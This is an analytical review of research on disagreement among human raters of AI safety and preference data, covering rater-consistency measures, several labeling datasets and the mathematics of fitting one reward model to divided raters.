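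### Raters without a common scale

Rasch models assume that all raters perceive the same underlying quantity and differ only in where they set their thresholds. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, by Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues at Google (2025), proposes measures that don't require this assumption. It assumes instead that each rater has a personal sense of how severe a violation is, and that higher perceived severity makes higher scores more likely. The measures capture how well a rater's scores track an outside reference that marks each item safe or unsafe. The reference can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd.

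The measure they call monotonic precision area checks whether each step up the scale means something. Imagine two raters who score images from 0 to 4:

| Score given | Rater X: share the reference marks unsafe | Rater Y: share the reference marks unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |

Each higher score from X indicates more danger, whereas Y uses 1 to 4 interchangeably. The measure takes each score's share, subtracts the highest share reached by each point lower on the scale, and adds up the differences. It then divides the sum by its maximum, which is 6 on a five-point scale. X gets 4/6, or 0.67, and Y gets 2/6, or 0.33.

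The second measure, weighted recall area, amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. In simulations, shifting many of the raters' scores downward reduced the recall area but barely affected the precision area. Scoring mild items 0 and severe items at random above 0 had the opposite effect. A rater with a high precision area and a low recall area may therefore only be using the scale differently, while low values on both suggest a different idea of severity, a misunderstanding or a bad reference.

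Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to demographic groups who had rated AI-generated images, using each group's most common score for an image. When trained raters were the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest precision areas, though their recall areas were similar to other groups'. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters had the lowest precision and recall areas. Which group looks unresponsive therefore depends on whose judgment is used as the reference.

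This makes the measures useful for finding disagreements worth examining but risky as a test for hiring raters. A careless rater and a careful rater who uses different criteria can both get a low value. Mishra and colleagues suggest selecting the most responsive raters within every group, but they warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend looking at the items behind a low value.

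### Rules inferred from labels

Most of these methods can show that criteria differ, but they don't say what the criteria are. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer them from each rater's labels, without asking the rater to explain anything. Their Annotator Policy Models work as follows:

1. A language model lists the safety-related concepts in a large set of texts, and the researchers merge similar ones. One dataset gave 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "evasion techniques".
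2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average.
3. For each rater, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts are present. One version adds up weights, none of them negative. The other learns rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions weaponry, or mentions both substances and ways of taking drugs".
4. The researchers compare raters by listing the concepts or rules that one model uses and another doesn't.

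They first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. On new texts, the simple models predicted 71% to 83% of these raters' labels correctly, so the paper's summary figure of more than 80% holds for only some of them. The rules caught 47% to 78% of the texts that an AI rater had called unsafe. Accuracy on the datasets' original labels ranged from 76% to 91%. None of these figures measures how well the method predicts an individual person's labels.

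The method recovered differences that the researchers had planted. They told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred criteria differed in just those ways. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly made them unsafe. The AI raters' new labels mostly matched the predictions, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to people, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. They compared each rater's inferred rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels, and sorted what they found into three kinds of disagreement:

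- **Error.** Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. The task was to judge only the chatbot.
- **Unclear policy.** Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. The policy didn't settle either case.
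- **Differing values.** Demographic groups had different rules. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

### Error, unclear policy or differing values

The distinction is attractive because the three kinds of disagreement call for different responses. A developer can retrain raters who made an error, rewrite an unclear policy, and deliberate about whose values to follow. But the inferred rules show only what a rater reacts to, and the researchers then decide which kind each disagreement is.

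The flat-Earth example shows how hard that decision is. The Millennial raters objected to a chatbot that changed the subject, which is also one of the examples of unclear policy. Nothing in the labels justifies attributing this objection to values when a generation shares it but to unclear wording when individuals raise it. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary between ambiguity and differing values "can often be blurry". Clarifying an ambiguous policy usually requires choosing between values. Deciding whether a chatbot must correct a false claim, for example, means weighing politeness against accuracy.

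What counts as an error is a little clearer here, because the instructions said to judge only the chatbot. But a rater who flags a polite reply to a hateful user may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and decided that politeness was the wrong response, and the labels would be the same in either case.

The method can also make a threshold difference look like a criterion difference. Its concepts are either present or absent, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a mention of weapons is. If two raters care equally about weapons but one flags only the worst cases, the more cautious rater's model may contain a weapons rule that the other's lacks. The version with weights has a baseline that can absorb some of the threshold difference. The version with rules has no such baseline, and Oesterling and colleagues used that version to compare the individual DICES raters with the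 experts.

A follow-up experiment could separate the three kinds better than any model of existing labels. After finding a disputed rule, a developer could explain the task again, which should eliminate errors, and then write an explicit instruction about changing the subject. If raters' labels converged, the old wording had been a cause of the disagreement. Raters might still think the new instruction is wrong, so the developer would also have to ask whether they agreed with it. Oesterling and colleagues leave the testing of revised policies to future work.

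### How many ratings the models need

Estimating a rater's threshold takes fairly few answers. If the positions of the items are known, n yes-or-no answers give a standard error of about 2/√n at best, which is 0.4 for 24 answers and 0.2 for 100. A developer would need about 30 answers from each of two raters to show with reasonable confidence that their thresholds differ by 1 unit. All of those answers would have to be about borderline items, because answers about obvious cases provide almost no information about where a rater draws the line.

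Estimating each rater's consistency takes more data. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) includes an essay-marking example in which each rater gave 365 to 535 ratings.

Criterion differences take the most data to estimate, because each group needs its own position for every item. The same arithmetic applies to items, so ratings from 52 people, the size of the smallest fish group, give an item's position with a standard error of about 0.3. With four people the standard error is about 1, as large as many of the differences a developer would be looking for. A preference dataset with three to five ratings per pair therefore has too few ratings to estimate a separate position for each pair in each group.

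| Study | Ratings per person | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| Verheyen and Storms | 24 items in each category | 250 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 26 comments, ten questions each | over 200 for reference comments, about 4 for the rest |
| Oesterling and colleagues, on DICES | 350 conversations | 123 |

Developers need fewer raters per item if they describe items by shared features. Annotator Policy Models use concepts as these features, and rater-specific reward models use features learned from text. A rater's labels on one request about weapons then help predict their labels on other such requests. But this only works if the features capture what raters care about and each rater labels enough items to show a pattern.

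In the hate speech project, raters took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments each, and the six shared comments were enough to link thousands of raters who otherwise had few comments in common. A developer could adopt this practical compromise by giving raters a shared set of a few dozen borderline requests, and could repeat some of them in a later session to see who changes criteria. The developer would also have to store a rater ID with every label, because without IDs the labels from the four raters at the start of this section would be reduced to two 50% votes.

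## Audits of preference and safety datasets

A few public datasets keep every rater's labels, and researchers have used them to study what raters disagree about and whether the same rater gives the same answer twice. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, suggests treating such disagreement as error if it shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise, and otherwise as a difference of opinion that a developer may want to keep.

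### A hundred people and 150 requests

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to collect requests that divide people. They started with 5,692 prompts from an AI safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. From the resulting 62,612 prompts, a search algorithm picked 150 that covered many types of harm. The researchers aimed to take 64% of the 150 from the three middle levels of harmfulness and 2% from the two extremes.

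They then recruited 100 people in the United States, who each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. The researchers told raters to use their own values for everything in between.

Average ratings rose with the language model's target harm level, but the correlation was only 0.59, so people often didn't rate requests meant to be moderately harmful that way. Raters disagreed most at target levels of 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The scale explains part of this pattern, because a prompt's ratings have little room to vary when their average is close to 0 or 100.

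Li and colleagues also found that features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. The figures for traits understate their share of the disagreement between raters, because the total variation includes differences between mild and severe requests, which raters' traits can't explain. Still, a person's age, politics, education and values do little to predict how they will rate a request.

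A person's earlier ratings are more useful. Li and colleagues gave language models information about 100 of the prompts and asked them to predict each rater's scores on the other 50. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| What the model received | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The average ratings of 100 prompts | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values, based on their ratings | 23.3 |
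| The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 19.6 |

Personal ratings cut the error by about 6 points compared with average ratings. But they may have helped only by showing how high or low each person tends to score. One could check this by adding each person's usual distance from the average to the average rating for each prompt, then testing whether the language model does better than this baseline. The main comparison doesn't include it, so the gain could come from threshold differences, criterion differences or both.

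The comparison also included WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts safe or harmful. Its labels were off by 40 points on average, slightly worse than random guessing (39), because a yes-or-no label is far from any rating near the middle of the scale. Using WildGuard's probabilities instead of its labels reduced the error to 36.

PluriHarms is good evidence of how people divide over borderline requests. It doesn't measure how common such requests are, because a language model wrote the prompts and the researchers chose them to provoke disagreement.

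### Real comments and wider groups of raters

An older study found a similar pattern in text written by people. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people per comment. In a pilot, they sorted the comments by their score on Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Raters agreed 90% of the time on the lowest-scoring comments and 80% on the highest-scoring, but only 65% on comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

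The researchers then chose more comments from the contested range, so their overall figure is also higher than it would be for ordinary comments. The five raters gave the same answer on a five-point scale for only 15% of comments.

Raters who agreed that a comment was toxic seldom agreed on why. When all five raters called a comment toxic, they all picked the same categories, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time. This test is very strict because raters could pick several categories, but the usual agreement coefficient for categories was also low (a median of 0.10). Raters can therefore agree unanimously that a comment is toxic while applying different criteria. A developer who trained separate filters for threats and insults on these labels would find much less agreement than the toxicity ratings suggest.

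The two studies also disagree about which people are strict:

- **Education.** People with advanced degrees were more likely to call a comment toxic in the older study, but more educated raters gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms.
- **Religion.** It was one of the strongest predictors in the older study, where people who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. Li and colleagues' model did not select it as a predictor.
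- **Experience of abuse.** Both studies linked it to harsher ratings, but Kumar and colleagues found this only for people who had been targets. Those who had merely witnessed abuse were more lenient.

The tasks differed, and 100 raters are too few to compare many groups. But the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that a demographic group is strict in general, or that a correction for that group in one dataset will work in another.

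Two other datasets use a wide range of raters instead of selecting contested items. DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations and details about the raters. In the part with 123 raters per conversation, a 50% vote has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 29 points with three raters. Having this many raters makes it possible to compare groups on the same conversation. The generational split over a polite reply to a flat-Earther came from these ratings.

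For PRISM, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the models' answers. Preferences varied with the person and the context, and the ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample. A company that tests its models only on people from one country could therefore choose a different model than it would with a broader sample. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely rated the same answer. PRISM is therefore better evidence of what different people like than of how often they agree on a given item.

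### Hateful, offensive or normal

Many datasets have only three raters per item, which makes a divided vote much harder to interpret. In HateXplain, three crowd workers labeled each of 20,148 online posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers take this as a sign that people set different thresholds for hate.

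Disagreement is modestly concentrated between "hate speech" and "offensive". That pair accounts for 43% of divided posts, compared with about a third if splits were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. In the other 57%, at least one worker called the post normal, which matters more to a developer deciding whether to block it. The researchers also point out that workers divided most often on posts with the majority label "offensive" (68%, compared with 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts). But "offensive" is the middle label, so a worker can depart from it in either direction.

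The words that workers highlighted to justify their labels are stronger evidence that they did not disagree because of misreading. Misreading should have led workers who chose different labels to highlight different words. On posts that split between "hate speech" and "offensive", two workers' highlights overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.59 on average, where 1 is identical) as when they chose the same one (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

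This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the workers differed only in their thresholds. They may also have used different criteria. For example, one worker may highlight a slur because they consider any slur hateful, while another highlights the same slur to point out that it targets nobody in particular.

Random mistakes could also produce many of the splits. Suppose every post had a clear answer, and each worker chose the wrong label out of two 20% of the time. Three workers would then disagree on 48% of posts (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³), almost exactly the observed rate. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters they can't distinguish differences in thresholds from random mistakes.

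They also trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one that learned each worker's labels separately. All three were about 80% accurate on unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% accurate on divided ones. They conclude that better training methods can't solve the problem and that labeling has to change.

The accuracy figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because they count the majority label as correct. When three workers split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them would match the majority only 67% of the time. The classifiers' confidence is more informative, and it suggests that majority labels made the classifier overconfident on the posts that people found hardest. When the classifiers were wrong about a post that split workers between "hate speech" and "offensive", the one trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average, compared with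 65% for the soft-label version and 50% for the version that modeled workers separately.

### Why people prefer different answers

Preference labels offer a better test of the view that disagreement is mostly error, because researchers can read both answers and look for a good reason to prefer each. *Diverging Preferences* examines divided pairs this way in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where raters chose opposite winners less often (24% of pairs). It lists ten causes of disagreement, drawn from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Because a pair can have several causes, the percentages in each column add up to about 160%.

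| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | whether to use lists or headings, and how | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | whether there is a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
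| Complexity | how much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal or refusal | which of two ways to decline is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | whether to hold back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | whether to attempt a task that may be beyond the model | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and interpretation. By their test, an unclear task is fixable because the user could explain what they meant, but an explanation wouldn't make a rater who likes short answers prefer long ones. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements about safety and styles of refusal were common in the MultiPref sample but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so a developer can't assume that the causes in one dataset apply to another.

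The table is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that disagreement is mostly error. "Errors" here means mistakes in the AI systems' answers, and the list has no category for careless rating. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text, without asking the raters. If a rater clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long answer and one short one, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The causes were also hard to identify. When three of the researchers labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

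So the audit shows that most divided pairs gave raters a good reason to disagree, but it doesn't show that they disagreed for that reason. Discussions between raters are more direct evidence of why they disagree. In those recorded for the TASTE benchmark, misreading and ignorance of earlier work accounted for only about a quarter of disagreements. This also suggests that error causes a minority of disagreements, although those raters were experts who had time to argue.

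*Diverging Preferences* then tests whether standard reward models can tell a unanimous choice from a contested one. The researchers trained one version of a reward model on majority labels and another on every rater's label as a separate record. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the answer it favored. These are the averages for MultiPref:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
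|---|---|---|
| Nobody preferred the losing answer | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Raters divided | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Both versions were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. This is expected for the version trained on majority labels, given how the loss is calculated.

The result for the version trained on every label is more surprising, because separate records should in principle preserve a split vote. But a reward model has to predict splits on pairs it has never seen. This one seems to have learned that people often disagree, but not on which pairs, so it became less confident on every pair.

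The models did slightly better on HelpSteer2. The version trained on every label gave its favored answer an average probability of 0.72 on agreed pairs and 0.68 on contested ones. The test sets were small, with 127 agreed and 178 contested pairs in MultiPref. The reward models used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a larger model might predict disagreement better. The researchers also found that a reward model designed to predict the spread of ratings was better at identifying contested pairs.

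### When raters accept several answers

A rater's choice between two answers also doesn't show whether they would have accepted the one they didn't choose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants three AI answers to each prompt and asked whether each answer was acceptable. The prompts covered local issues such as religion, language and work. The final dataset has 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants judging the answers to each prompt.

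On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate habits, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between business communication and national identity. Chua and colleagues argue that such answers are valid from different cultural points of view, and that a single reward keeps only one of them.

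The 79% figure is weak evidence for this argument, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. The answers may also have been too similar to represent different points of view. The researchers wanted one answer that agreed with the prompt, one that disagreed and one that balanced the two, but the language models often wrote cautious answers that resembled each other.

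Participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, so the rejected answer in a preference pair is often one the rater would also have accepted. A developer who treats rejected answers as examples of bad behavior will often be wrong.

### The same exchange, scored twice

These audits compare answers from different people, so they can't show how many raters would change their own answers if asked again, as students in the laboratory did a month later. In survey research, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people answered the same policy questions almost at random when interviewers asked them again. Zhang and colleagues list changes in a rater's beliefs over time as one cause of disagreement about toxicity.

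Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where a person had happened to score the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. One rater gave three very different scores to a greeting, and another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and at 15.

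The researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large gaps occur but not how often. They also report that people gave inconsistent scores to 20% of a larger set of near-duplicate pairs. But the answers were the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, so many of the differences in score may have been justified.

In a robustness check, the rate was about 55% and almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, probably because PRISM collects scores for several different answers to each prompt. Neither figure is a true retest rate.

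Even the 44 identical cases may not all be retests, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as scores from different occasions. People in PRISM often scored answers side by side, and later in a conversation they compared two answers from the same model, so some of the identical answers may have been on the screen together. A rater may also have given a greeting a low score because the answer next to it was warmer.

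The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The rater had no real preference and gave a number because the form required one.
- **Constructed preferences (14).** The rater formed a judgment on the spot, based on whatever stood out at the time.
- **Measurement artifacts (4).** The rater seems to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task.
- **A genuine but unsettled preference (1).** The rater seemed to have a real view on a political question but hadn't settled it.

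The sorting depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to prefer one score over another. They considered such a reason implausible for greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, so they classified all 18 of these cases as non-attitudes. The link between content and type therefore follows largely from how they sorted the cases, though they describe it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

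### The same request in different words

PluriHarms never repeats a prompt, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be paraphrases.

| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48 and 49 | 22% |
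| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The researchers highlight the reactor pair, where one rater scored the prompts 100 and 0. But the group's average also fell 15 points between the two wordings, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference. The higher-rated prompt asks how to override controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which could sound like an engineering goal.

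The app pair is better evidence that individual raters change their judgments. The two averages were almost the same, yet more than a fifth of the raters changed their ratings by over 30 points, some up and some down. The contrast with the Goldman Sachs pair also fits the laboratory finding that people are consistent on clear cases but not on borderline ones.

In each of the other four pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful. About 8% of the scores were in the opposite direction by more than 15 points. Some of these raters may not have been paying attention, but others may have had reasons to disagree. For example, the researcher expected a question about objects used for self-injury to seem less harmful if the user said they wanted to avoid the risks. A rater who distrusts stated intentions might not agree.

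### Constructed preferences or shifting criteria

The 14 "constructed preferences" could equally reflect raters switching criteria. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem suitably balanced or unhelpfully evasive, depending on which aspect stood out. If so, the rater may care about both balance and directness but weigh them differently each time. Verheyen and colleagues explained some of their students' changed answers about sports in the same way.

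The two descriptions predict the same scores but suggest different remedies. If the rater has no settled view, the developer should give the label less weight. If the rater has two settled criteria, balance and directness, the developer could ask about each separately and might get steady answers to both. To test which description is better, raters could score some answers twice overall and twice on each criterion, and explain their scores. If the criterion scores stayed stable while the overall scores and explanations changed together, shifting criteria would be the better description.

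Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable labels can still be useful. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as that of a rater who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts. But they worry that the same statistics could come from a rater with no preference, or from one reacting to wording that a reward model should ignore.

### What filtering raters does to the labels

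Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the filter they used measured something other than whether raters contradicted themselves.

The researchers calculated how much each rater's scores varied within each theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same rater's scores. They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

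Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to serious. A rater who scores all five at 80 has a ratio of zero and looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high ratio but may have read them more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful their prompts were, so the filter may favor raters who react to a request's topic over those who notice its details.

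This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments, but people who score everything on a worrying topic as dangerous would look both consistent and strict by this measure.

The published 18.6% appears to add the results of two opposite filters. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The dataset is also full of borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily.

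Even so, the filter changed a substantial share of the labels (11%) and made the ratings stricter, so a developer who adopted it as a quality check would also be changing the safety policy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it, so they found no separate group of bad raters to remove.

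True retests would be a sounder basis for judging raters, and they needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Each repeat should come at least 20 items after the original, preferably in a later session. If a rater gives the same answer 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters.

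### What alignment papers report

Most research on aligning AI leaves out basic facts about the raters. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they read said how many raters took part, and the number was usually below 100. 91% of the papers didn't specify whose values the research was meant to follow.

The count of 29 is rough. Some of the 94 papers used AI models instead of human raters, so they had no number to report. Smart and colleagues also say that 77% of the papers with human raters left out the number. That can't be right if 29 papers gave it, because there would have to be about 126 papers with human raters, and there were only 94 papers in total. They agreed with each other on this question only 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. Reporting is evidently poor, but the exact share of papers that omit the number is uncertain.

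To audit a dataset, researchers need each rater's individual labels as well as the number of raters. According to *Diverging Preferences*, earlier public preference datasets either had one rater per item or released only the merged labels. The paper could examine the causes of disagreement only because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams helped release the individual labels. Measuring how often people contradict themselves also requires planned repeats of the same items, which even PluriHarms lacks, despite having 150 ratings from each person.

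## Mathematical results on fitting one reward to divided raters

Even when a developer keeps every rater's labels, the standard method fits a single reward to all of them together, giving each response one score. This pooled reward estimates something the raters share if they differ only because they sometimes waver, but what it estimates is less obvious if they want different things. Most of the mathematical work on this question compares the pooled reward with each response's average value to the raters.

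### A majority with weaker preferences

Suppose 60% of raters value answer X over answer Y by 2 units, and 40% value Y over X by 4 units. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, raters in the first group pick X 88% of the time, and raters in the second pick Y 98% of the time.

| Group | Value of X minus value of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 2 | 88.1% |
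| 40% of raters | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone, averaged | −0.4 | 53.6% |

Y is better than X by 0.4 on average. But X gets 53.6% of the votes, so the reward fitted to the pooled votes ranks X higher, by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. Collecting more votes makes the 53.6% estimate more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

This happens because making a strong preference stronger barely changes the votes. If the second group preferred Y by 400 units instead of 4, X would still get 52.8% of the votes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example with a 70% majority. It also shows that, for a simple class of reward models, pooling raters amounts to taking a weighted average of their values, with the least weight on those whose choices are most consistent.

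No other way of analyzing the same votes would fix this, because a population in which everyone preferred X by 0.14 would also give X 53.6% of the votes, and in that population X would be better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when something unrecorded affects raters' choices, even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response has the higher average value.

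*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training the system on the reward can magnify even a gap of 0.14. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an initially neutral system would end up giving X about four times as often as Y. If the reward were the average value, the system would give Y about 55 times as often as X.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two responses, a pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, named after a voting method. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. The fitting loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the Bradley-Terry model, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank responses by their actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give every response its own score, and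 raters who see every pair equally often.

Borda count can also be read as an average of percentiles. Each rater contributes only a response's rank among the alternatives, so a rater's first choice counts the same whether they desperately need it or slightly prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the pooled reward trains the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater who wants one response to win can help it by always voting against its closest rival, even when the rival is better than the response it is being compared with.

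Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of rater. The Borda counts follow from their values:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to raters who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to raters who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to raters who mildly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
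| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, though the margins here are so thin that the pooled reward is nearly the same for all three lengths.

Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. In another of their examples, one type of rater values answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average value. Yet if C's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, the pooled reward's top-ranked answer changes from B to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains why. When no set of scores reproduces all the vote shares, training finds the closest fit, and pairs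 that raters compare more often count for more in that fit.

Shirali and colleagues estimated how much political groups valued each answer option in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions, and the winner for 136 (9%), just by changing how often each option came up for comparison. They searched for changes that would work, so an ordinary change in sampling would have these effects less often.

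### When pooling recovers the common ranking

There is also a mathematical case for pooling. Suppose each rater's value for a response is a shared value plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and equally spread for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled reward then ranks responses by their average value. Lapses of attention and passing moods plausibly cause deviations of this kind, and a developer whose raters differ in no other way can safely pool their votes.

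Aouad and colleagues show that the majority favors the better response in every pair as long as raters' deviations are symmetric, meaning that large deviations are equally common in both directions. This weaker condition fails in the 60-40 example, where many raters lean slightly one way and fewer lean strongly the other. They propose training the reward model to match as many votes as possible, regardless of the size of the score gaps. In a simulation with AI-generated personas, this method cut disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%, but it would still rank X first in the 60-40 example.

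Real disagreement probably isn't spread equally across responses, since both the laboratory experiments and the audits found more of it on borderline items. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a case like this, with options whose average values run evenly from 0 to 1. Raters agree on the value of every option below 0.8. Above that, half the raters value an option at twice its average and half value it at zero. An option with an average value of 0.9 then has a Borda count of 50%, while an uncontroversial option at 0.7 has 80%. So pooling gives lower scores to responses that divide people, even when they are better on average.

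### What it takes to find the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that average value is the natural target for a system that has to treat everyone alike. Votes depend only on differences in value, so adding 10 to all of one group's values would leave its votes unchanged. It would also raise every response's average equally, so the same response would still have the highest average. But it could change the winner under a rule such as "choose the response that is best for the worst-off group", because another group might now count as worst off. This argument rules out many alternatives but still allows weighted averages, which could favor disadvantaged groups.

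Direct alignment, whose best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the system on comparisons without a separate reward model. It cannot reach this target with anonymous single votes. If the developer can link pairs of votes from the same person, it can estimate how much raters differ and partly correct for it. The correction is approximate and works best when raters don't differ much.

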